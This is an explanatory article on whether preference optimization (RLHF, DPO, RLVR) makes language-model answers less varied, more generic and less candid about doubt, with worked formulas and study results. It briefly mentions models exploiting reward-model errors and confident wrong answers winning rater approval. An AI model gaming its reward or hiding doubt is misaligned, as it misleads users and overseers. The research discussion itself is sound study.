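# Does preference optimization trade candor and idiosyncrasy for polish?

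## How does preference optimization work, and what is it said to remove?

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments about which of two or more answers is better. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities it assigns. Preference optimization raises the probability of answers that a judge picked over others. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and which Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have also used.

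*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a large gain in usefulness from preference optimization. It described InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, which was built from GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Critics say such training also makes a model's answers alike, gives them one generic style, and makes the model leave out doubts that a reader would want to know about.

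### From base model to assistant

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" to illustrate the complaint that preference optimization makes responses less varied. In its example, an assistant gets the request five times and tells the same joke each time, that the coffee filed a police report because it got "mugged". Other jokes were available, such as that cold brew is coffee that took a gap year, or that the latte went to therapy because it had too much foam to deal with.

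Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, so it won't necessarily answer a request. Asked for a joke, it may produce one, or it may continue with "Tell me a joke about tea", because lists of such lines exist on the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model, was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then moved on to gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

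Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still predicts the next word, but it now trains on requests paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate. For InstructGPT, about 40 OpenAI contractors wrote many of these answers, and the dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, the model reliably answers the coffee request with a joke, though which joke it tells still depends partly on chance.

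A contractor then ranks several answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, each contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI paid for only one opinion on most comparisons.

### The score and the objective

Comparisons cover only the answers that people happened to see. To judge new ones, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

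P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. If the "mugged" joke scores 2 and the gap-year joke scores 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

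If the other joke has a 73% chance of winning, the gap-year joke would still win about 27% of comparisons. The size of the difference between their scores reflects that minority preference. But the next stage maximizes the score, so it treats the joke that usually loses as the worse one.

In that stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities toward the answers that scored well. The objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

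E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer drawn from the model in training, π that model's probabilities, and π₀ the probabilities of the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over answers drawn from the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the model in training puts more probability on answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The weight β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized.

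Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because a reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, and a model trained too hard to raise its reward score ends up exploiting the errors. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say the penalty is also meant to preserve the variety of answers and keep the model from settling on single high-scoring ones.

How well the KL penalty preserves variety depends on its weight, β. If the starting model tells four coffee jokes equally often, a new model that tells only one of them has a KL divergence of ln 4, about 1.39. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used β = 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which would make the penalty for telling only one joke about 0.07 points of reward. If one joke's reward is 0.1 higher than each of the others', it wins 52.5% of comparisons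 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Even after the penalty, telling only that joke scores higher than telling all four equally often, though a mixture that favors it scores higher than either.

### Variants: DPO, AI judges, checkable answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective's exact solution, which ties an answer's reward to how far its probability has moved from the starting model. DPO uses this to replace each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). An unknown term that depends only on the prompt cancels, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Developers can compute the resulting loss directly from stored pairs, so the model need not write new answers during training. Training on this loss raises the probability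 of the chosen joke relative to the rejected one, and β plays the same role as before.

The judge can also be another language model, which reads both jokes, often with a written rubric, and picks one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, note that the preference data for one version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, includes pairs that GPT models judged. The mathematics is the same, but the score then reflects the judge model's choices instead of a person's, so a result about "human preferences" may in fact be about that model's habits.

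Training on checkable answers (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic test, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs as specified. No such test exists for whether a coffee joke is funny. A correctness check also gives no direct credit for warmth or an assured tone, which human raters may well reward. RLVR can still narrow what a model does by reinforcing whichever route to the right answer succeeds most often. The Olmo 3 version has no KL penalty, so conclusions about β do not apply to it.

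### Three different losses

The complaint bundles together claims about variety, style and expressed doubt. They call for different evidence.

The claim about variety is that repeated answers to the same prompt become alike. One can test this by asking for the coffee joke many times before and after the training and comparing the two sets of answers. Kirk and colleagues use a measure called per-input diversity. They draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, measure how much the answers to each prompt differ, and average the results. In an early study, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a joke. Of the 1,008 jokes they got, more than 90% were the same 25, and four puns, on a scarecrow, a tomato, a math book and atoms, made up half the total. This shows that a finished assistant repeats itself, but they had no access to the model at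 earlier stages, so they could infer little about where the repetition came from.

Whether answers are alike also depends on whether we compare their wording or their meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that the wording of repeated answers stayed varied or became more varied, while their meanings converged. Counting distinct phrases would not have detected this loss of variety in meaning.

Generic style is what answers to different prompts have in common. One can ask for jokes about coffee, taxes and marriage and see whether they share a structure, or take one answer to each of many prompts and measure how varied the answers are, which Kirk and colleagues call across-input diversity. That measure is rather blunt, because texts on different topics differ even when their style is identical. Comparison with human writing is more direct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026)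 summarizes work by Paech and colleagues, who define "slop" as phrasing that appears orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human text. Their types of slop include stock character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions. To attribute slop to preference optimization, one would need to see the excess appear or grow during that stage of training.

Testing whether preference optimization removes expressed doubt requires factual questions, such as a few hundred about the history of coffee, because jokes have no right answer. Researchers could count hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", separately for right and wrong answers. Fewer hedges after training would support the claim only if accuracy had not risen to match, since a model that is right more often has less reason to hedge. Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it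 is right, is a related measurement, but researchers often compute it from the model's internal probabilities, which can reflect doubt that its written answers leave out.

Any of these losses can occur alone. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked repeatedly for a joke about machine learning, they got different jokes, all in the same question-and-answer form. A model that always told the same odd joke would keep an unusual style but lose variety in content. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give an example involving doubt. An assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a question is yes. It could say "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once, or it could say "probably" every time. They consider the constant "probably" better. The answer never varies, but every reader learns of the doubt, while the varied answers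 mislead anyone who sees only one of them.

Preference optimization can add or remove hedges depending on what the judges reward, because its objective has no term for doubt. Casper and colleagues warn that a confident tone can win approval even when the answer is wrong, which would train hedging away. Ouyang and colleagues saw the opposite in InstructGPT. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities. They suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher.

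### What lies between a base model and an assistant

Much of the cited evidence comes from comparing a base model with a finished assistant. That comparison is hard to interpret because preference optimization is only one of the steps in between, and the number of steps has grown. InstructGPT was trained with SFT and then RLHF. Lambert describes Tülu 3 as training on about a million imitation examples, mostly synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1 alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning over four stages, with general preference rewards only in the last. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and then train one final model to reproduce their behavior.

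If an assistant tells the "mugged" joke every time and its base model does not, the reason may be that raters liked the joke. But the SFT examples may also have come from one teacher model that told it constantly, in which case the assistant learned to repeat the joke before anybody compared two answers.

A better comparison uses versions of the same model from just before and just after the preference stage. Kirk and colleagues did this by comparing RLHF models with the SFT models they were trained from. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports measurements of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Olmo model, as a base model and then after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Variety fell at every stage. These results suggest that preference optimization reduces variety, but that SFT and RLVR do too.

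Even between neighboring versions of a model, a small drop in variety at the preference stage may mean only that an earlier stage left little to remove. Karouzos and colleagues compared two lines of Olmo 3 models trained with the same sequence of methods on different data. The line trained on worked reasoning from just two teacher models lost most of its variety of meaning during SFT, and DPO then removed little more. DPO removed considerably more in the line whose SFT data came from a broader mix of sources.

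## Why would training on preferences make answers more alike?

The training objective has an exact solution, in which a slight preference among raters can lead the model to give the preferred kind of answer almost every time. Researchers agree on this mathematics but disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Some blame the raters' taste for familiar text, some the objective, and some the way a model learns from its own samples.

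### The optimal policy

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives its possible answers. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual device for such a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

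r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the starting model produces four coffee jokes equally often. If β = 0.05 and one joke's reward is 0.1 higher than the rest, the formula multiplies that joke's probability by exp(2), about 7.4, relative to each of the others. The optimal model then produces it 71% of the time, though only 52.5% of raters would pick it over any one of the others.

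*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that every other policy scores lower than π* by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximizing the objective therefore means moving the model toward π*, and one can work out what π* looks like before training. DPO has the same optimum. Real training may stop well short of it, so π* is a better guide to the direction of change than to the final probabilities.

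For any two answers, Z cancels:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Most of the theories below are claims about one of the quantities on the right: the starting ratio, the reward gap or β.

Here β is always the KL weight, so a small β means a weak penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses τ for this weight. Some papers use β for its inverse, so the exponent becomes β · r and a large β means a weak penalty.

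### How a small majority becomes a large one

Suppose the starting model uses two synonyms equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 1, the optimal model uses the first synonym 55% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. Lowering β to 0.05 raises the odds of 55 to 45 to the twentieth power, so the optimal model uses the first synonym about 98% of the time.

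| Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's use of it at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO, and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, a rater who hardly cares which synonym appears will choose each nearly equally often, but the optimal policy will still use one of them almost every time. When the split is that close, which word is favored could depend on which comparisons the raters happened to see.

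Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes reasonable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement may be noise. If a 55% preference for an answer is a noisy sign that it really is better, it makes sense for a model to give that answer nearly always. But this is harmful when the split reflects real differences of opinion, or when several approaches are worth trying. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that always picks the majority method will fail however many attempts it gets.

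The β values in the table are for rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Even if two papers both report β = 0.05, their training may favor high-reward answers to quite different degrees.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the similarity to the KL penalty, which limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. The penalty rewards both spread-out probabilities (entropy) and answers that had high probability under the starting model. Because one weight controls both rewards, developers can't increase variety without also pulling the model back toward where it began. Their proposed method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each reward its own weight.

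Removing the KL penalty would make answers even more alike. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward alone unavoidably turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. Without the penalty, the model would always give the preferred answer, even if only 51% of people preferred it. So the pressure toward one answer comes from the reward term, and the usual penalty is too weak to offset it.

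*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. Its proof is that π* gives a nonzero probability to every answer the starting model could give. That is true, but in the 80% row of the table at β = 0.1, the losing answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which is too low for any user to notice.

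### When the starting model is lopsided

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe a distortion that comes from the starting model's probabilities and remains at β = 1 even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, but the starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal odds of tea to coffee are (10/90) × (60/40), or 1 to 6, so the trained model suggests tea about 14% of the time, although most people prefer it.

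If the starting model suggests coffee 99% of the time, the figure for tea drops to 1.5%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call "preference collapse", the starting model gives an answer practically no chance, and training doesn't make that answer likely even if raters prefer it. Replacing the KL divergence with other standard measures of distance doesn't prevent this, because the starting model is still in the formula.

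They also checked how lopsided real models' probabilities are by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing the probabilities that Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, two small open models, gave them. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains much of this. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less likely than a short one. If so, the finding is weaker evidence about minority opinions, because a model can still produce both opinions often, in different wordings, even when one text is a thousand times more likely than another.

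Dropping the starting model from the objective can make the output less fluent, because the starting probabilities carry the model's fluency as well as its biases. When Xiao and colleagues tried this with OPT-1.3B, the output stopped reading like human text. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is word by word, was about 2,344, against about 7 with the KL penalty.

### Typicality bias

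So far the reward has been whatever people prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that what people prefer is itself tilted toward the typical. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ comes from the base model and stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimal policy gives, before rescaling,

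π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only π₀(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and γ = 3, which would follow from α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5% in the trained model. A slight preference for the familiar can therefore make the base model's favorite joke much more common, even if people find all three equally funny.

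Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the gap in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. In all 28,283 pairs, with a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were a little lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

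These numbers can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the test used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the sum over all the tokens in the answer. For jokes of 20 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.03 on the sum. At β = 0.05, that makes γ about 1.6, and the probabilities of the three jokes would move from 50, 30 and 20% to about 59, 27 and 14%. At β = 0.01, γ would be about 3.9. The size of the effect depends heavily on answer length and β, so the HelpSteer test doesn't establish how large it is.

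The test also doesn't establish that the preference is a bias. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organized or more complete, and such text may also be more typical. Garbled phrasing, for example, is improbable under any base model, and raters are right to mark it down. The sharpening would be mathematically the same if raters were responding to quality, but some of the lost variety would be worse answers. Matching on correctness also does little to control for quality in jokes and stories, which have no correct answer.

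Zhang and colleagues also checked four more preference datasets using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 52 to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. They did not control for answer quality in this check. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the judge was GPT-4, so that result is weak evidence about human psychology.

The model also uses the base model's probabilities both as the measure of typicality and as the starting point of training. In practice, training usually starts from the SFT model. If SFT has changed which jokes are likely, the starting probabilities no longer match the measure of typicality, and the single exponent γ no longer describes the result exactly.

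### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, a model would give nearly all its probability to one kind of answer even if training solved the problem perfectly, with unlimited computing power and good data. A loss of variety may therefore mean that training worked.

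They identify two ways for this to happen. In the first, two answers start out equally likely, and a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The synonym example showed the same amplification with a much stronger penalty.

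When two answers have equal rewards, as two correct answers do in most RLVR, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal policy π* as in the starting model. If the starting model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does π*, and lowering β doesn't change this.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward answer to have a high probability. By that standard, a model can be collapsed even though training removed nothing. But if the question is whether training reduces variety, leaving the ratio between good answers unchanged is not a loss.

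Between these two cases, β determines whether the higher-reward answer or the more familiar one is more likely. In one of their examples, one answer has a reward of 1.0, and another has a reward of 0.75 but is nearly seven times as likely under the starting model. The two are equally probable in π* when β is about 0.13. The familiar answer is more probable when β is higher, and the higher-reward answer when it is lower. Both stay common only near that value.

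Either form of the KL penalty, reverse or forward, can yield a varied or a concentrated target, depending on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities. Many researchers had blamed reverse KL, the standard form, which averages over answers from the model in training and which textbooks describe as seeking a single peak. Forward KL, which averages over answers from the starting model, was thought to spread probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from simple models that, unlike language models, can't represent several peaks at once.

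Their simplest experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the base model favored.

The closed-form solution doesn't fully explain this. With equal rewards, π* keeps the starting ratio between 1 and 2, so a model that began by producing both should still have produced both after training. Runs that settled on 2 even reversed the base model's preference. The training process must have had some effect beyond what the objective specifies.

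GX-Chen and colleagues also altered the rewards so that π* would make all good answers equally likely. This preserved both answers in the number task, but the result was less clear on open-ended chat prompts. The average number of distinct answers rose from about 3.9 under ordinary training to between 4.1 and 4.6, but a measure of semantic diversity stayed at about 0.19, below the untrained model's 0.22.

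### Rich-get-richer learning

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of what happens along the way. Expected return is the average reward, the first term of the objective. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the gradient of the average reward in small steps. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

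d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

A model learns only from answers it samples, so it gets more updates from common answers than from rare ones. Suppose a model tells two good jokes, with reward 1, 50% and 30% of the time, and a bad joke, with reward 0, the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so each good joke has an advantage of 0.2. Each advantage is weighted by the joke's probability, so the log-ratio of the first good joke to the second grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. This creates a feedback loop in which the more common joke becomes more common relative to the other, although the two are equally good, and then gets an even larger share of the updates.

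Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't fully support their conclusion that collapse is inevitable as long as expected return is the objective, even when rewards are equal. If every possible outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. In the joke example, the drift also weakens as the bad joke disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink.

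They illustrate the loop with a grid in which two endpoints carry the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. Under ordinary training, the agent reached both endpoints early on, but later went to the one with more paths nearly every time. When each reward was divided by how often its outcome had appeared, the agent kept reaching both. The same correction helped a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions. In one set, which asks for causal graphs that fit some observations, the share of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44%. This is reasonable evidence that frequency matters, since the correction specifically targets frequency. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies the idea to outcomes that vary continuously.

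With a KL penalty of any positive strength β, the objective has a single optimum, π*, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting ratio. Ideal training that ran long enough should end there, whatever path it took. Sinha and colleagues therefore understate the penalty's effect when they say it merely opposes the pressure to collapse. But if β is tiny, the pull back toward the starting ratio is so weak that training may finish long before it takes effect, and with no penalty, as in the RLVR stage of Olmo 3, there is no pull.

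### Data, objective or optimizer?

An older explanation is that the optimizer makes answers more alike. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn consider a model that completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The standard update compares each reward with a running estimate of the average. Every "party" lowers the estimate, so the next "wedding" scores above it and is reinforced again, and this can go on forever. They propose a modified update under which the model would settle at choosing "wedding" about 63% of the time.

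Commenters replied that the fluctuating estimate is a side issue because, without a penalty for certainty, always saying "wedding" is the optimum, and an optimizer that reaches it is working correctly. Korbak and colleagues' result supports that objection. In a later note, Turner wrote that empirical evidence had made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models than it had when the post was written, but that the theoretical analysis still held under its assumptions.

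The explanations based on the data and on the objective differ partly in emphasis, and both can be right. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias in the data the more fundamental cause, because it would narrow answers even with a perfect reward model and optimizer. Xiao and colleagues argue that the objective distorts even perfectly measured preferences. Even if raters had no bias toward typical answers, a 55% majority would still become 98% at β = 0.05. With β = 1, a typicality weight of 0.1 would raise γ only to 1.1, which would hardly change the three jokes.

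The two explanations differ more sharply over equally good answers. In the closed-form solution, if two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rewards are never really equal, because raters score typical answers higher. Sinha and colleagues argue that the common answer can gain even when the rewards are equal. The number task favors Sinha and colleagues' explanation, at least for RLVR, because an automatic check gave 1 and 2 the same reward, with no human rater involved, and the model still settled on one of them. It is less clear whether the same drift matters much in chat models trained on human preferences, since their rewards are rarely tied.

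Evidence from real training runs suggests that the data plays a large role. In the Olmo 3 comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, the same methods had different effects on different data, so the method alone can't explain why answers become more alike. But the comparison doesn't show that typicality bias is the cause, because different SFT data also changes the starting probabilities that preference optimization builds on.

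All the accounts based on π* imply that a large enough β should keep the model's answers about as varied as the starting model's. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that raising β in a small Qwen model on checkable tasks preserved more distinct solutions, as expected, but made it less likely that at least one of eight attempts would be correct. In Kirk and colleagues' RLHF experiments, though, raising β did not restore diversity.

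## At which stage of training is variety lost, and how much?

The argument over which stage is responsible began with a mistake. In 2022 a researcher writing as Janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that the question has no one answer, and it often gave each successive word a probability above 99%. Janus was sampling at temperature 1, which draws words with exactly the probabilities the model assigns. Higher temperatures make those probabilities more even, but the replies hardly changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. When Janus altered a sentence midway and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending. Janus found no such tendency in davinci, an earlier model trained only to predict text.

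Janus blamed RLHF in the post's original title and discussed the finding with dozens of people for months before anyone objected. Then several sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to a later post, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on samples that people had rated highly. Like SFT, this method trains the model only to imitate examples, but human ratings determine which examples are used. So the post was not evidence about RLHF, though the sameness could still have come from human preferences.

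The later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), came from Conjecture, an AI safety company. Its researchers tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it lacked its predecessor's strong preference for one "random" number. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more evenly than the trained models. The researchers argued that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model near its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such restraint. But the restraint is weak at the usual values of β.

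The writer Gwern was unconvinced. In Gwern's use, davinci was the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 the least. Gwern suggested that next-word probabilities were the wrong measure, and cited an anecdote Janus had heard from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Researchers there had accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive text, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. Word by word, such stories might be as unpredictable as any others. Gwern proposed comparing whole texts by meaning, but one of the Conjecture researchers had already tried that and given up because the software rated similar texts as far apart.

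### Measures of variety

Later studies do compare whole answers. They draw several answers to a prompt, often 16, and score the set in up to four ways.

Distinct n-grams measure variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the measure counts how many different runs of one to five tokens the answers contain. Longer texts contain more different runs by chance, so researchers divide by the number they would expect from random drawing. With U different runs among T in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is

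U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

Sentence-embedding distance measures variety of meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, and answers with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. It is 0 when all the answers are identical and close to 1 when they are unrelated.

For logical diversity, a classifier estimates the probability that each answer implies or contradicts each of the others. The score is 1 minus the average of P(implies) − P(contradicts) across all pairs. It is 0 if the answers all imply one another, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and above 1 if they contradict one another more than they agree.

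The Vendi score estimates the effective number of modes, or distinct kinds of answer, in a set. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the K × K matrix of cosines between the answers, divided by K. If 16 answers are two unrelated jokes repeated eight times each, the nonzero eigenvalues are ½ and ½ and the score is 2. If one joke appears twelve times and the other four, the score drops to about 1.75.

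Diversity measures based on n-grams and embeddings miss some kinds of sameness. Sixteen stories about different people may score as diverse on both even if they all follow the same plot. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that emotional arcs and types of opening converged in creative writing even with training methods meant to preserve diversity. Others had judged the success of those methods by wording and embeddings.

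*I've Seen How This Goes* proposes a measure that might detect patterns shared across answers. The score depends on the probability a base model assigns to the last answer, given the earlier ones. If the answers share a plot, the earlier ones should make the last one easier to predict. In a test on sets of texts that people had written to be either varied or alike, the measure classified about 85% of the sets correctly at its best, compared with 90% for sentence embeddings, an older measure.

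### RLHF compared with its starting model

In the first controlled study, Kirk and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, using SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries and then RLHF with a reward model fitted to some 64,000 human comparisons. At temperature 1, the RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, as measured by wording and embedding distance. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the logical measure. The same trends appeared in OPT models of several sizes.

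Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly. Kirk and colleagues tested whether the reward model alone could explain this. They used it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model, so the raters' preferences still shaped the output, but without further training. The summaries it picked for different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed something beyond the raters' preferences, although picking from 16 candidates is weaker selection than a long training run can be.

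Raising β, which in theory should preserve variety, lowered both the quality of summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, so the trained models were probably not close to the theoretical optimum.

On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF models. They suspected that their measures were the reason, since these suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model in this test had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. If those answers were uniform, the SFT model may have picked up the uniformity before its own preference training began.

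Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's variety, so they could not show how much SFT had already removed. O'Mahony and colleagues followed a series of models through both SFT and reward-based training in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They report that these steps affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished texts differently, which fits Gwern's objection that one kind of variety can change without the other.

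### Three lines of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could start from the base model because the developers of Olmo 3 released a copy, or checkpoint, after every stage of training. They tested 13 of these 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks, including news summaries, math problems, programming, stories and questions about contested values. The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model.

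Two of them, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR on different data. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its DPO stage used about 200,000 preference pairs. Instruct's SFT stage used 2.2 million examples from sources including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and its DPO stage used about 260,000 preference pairs. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

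The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think had less variety left than Instruct when DPO began, and DPO removed a smaller share of it, about a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that after a narrow SFT stage, the better and worse answers in a pair are both close to what the model would write anyway, so DPO has little contrast to learn from. The two models were also trained on different DPO pairs, which may explain some of the gap.

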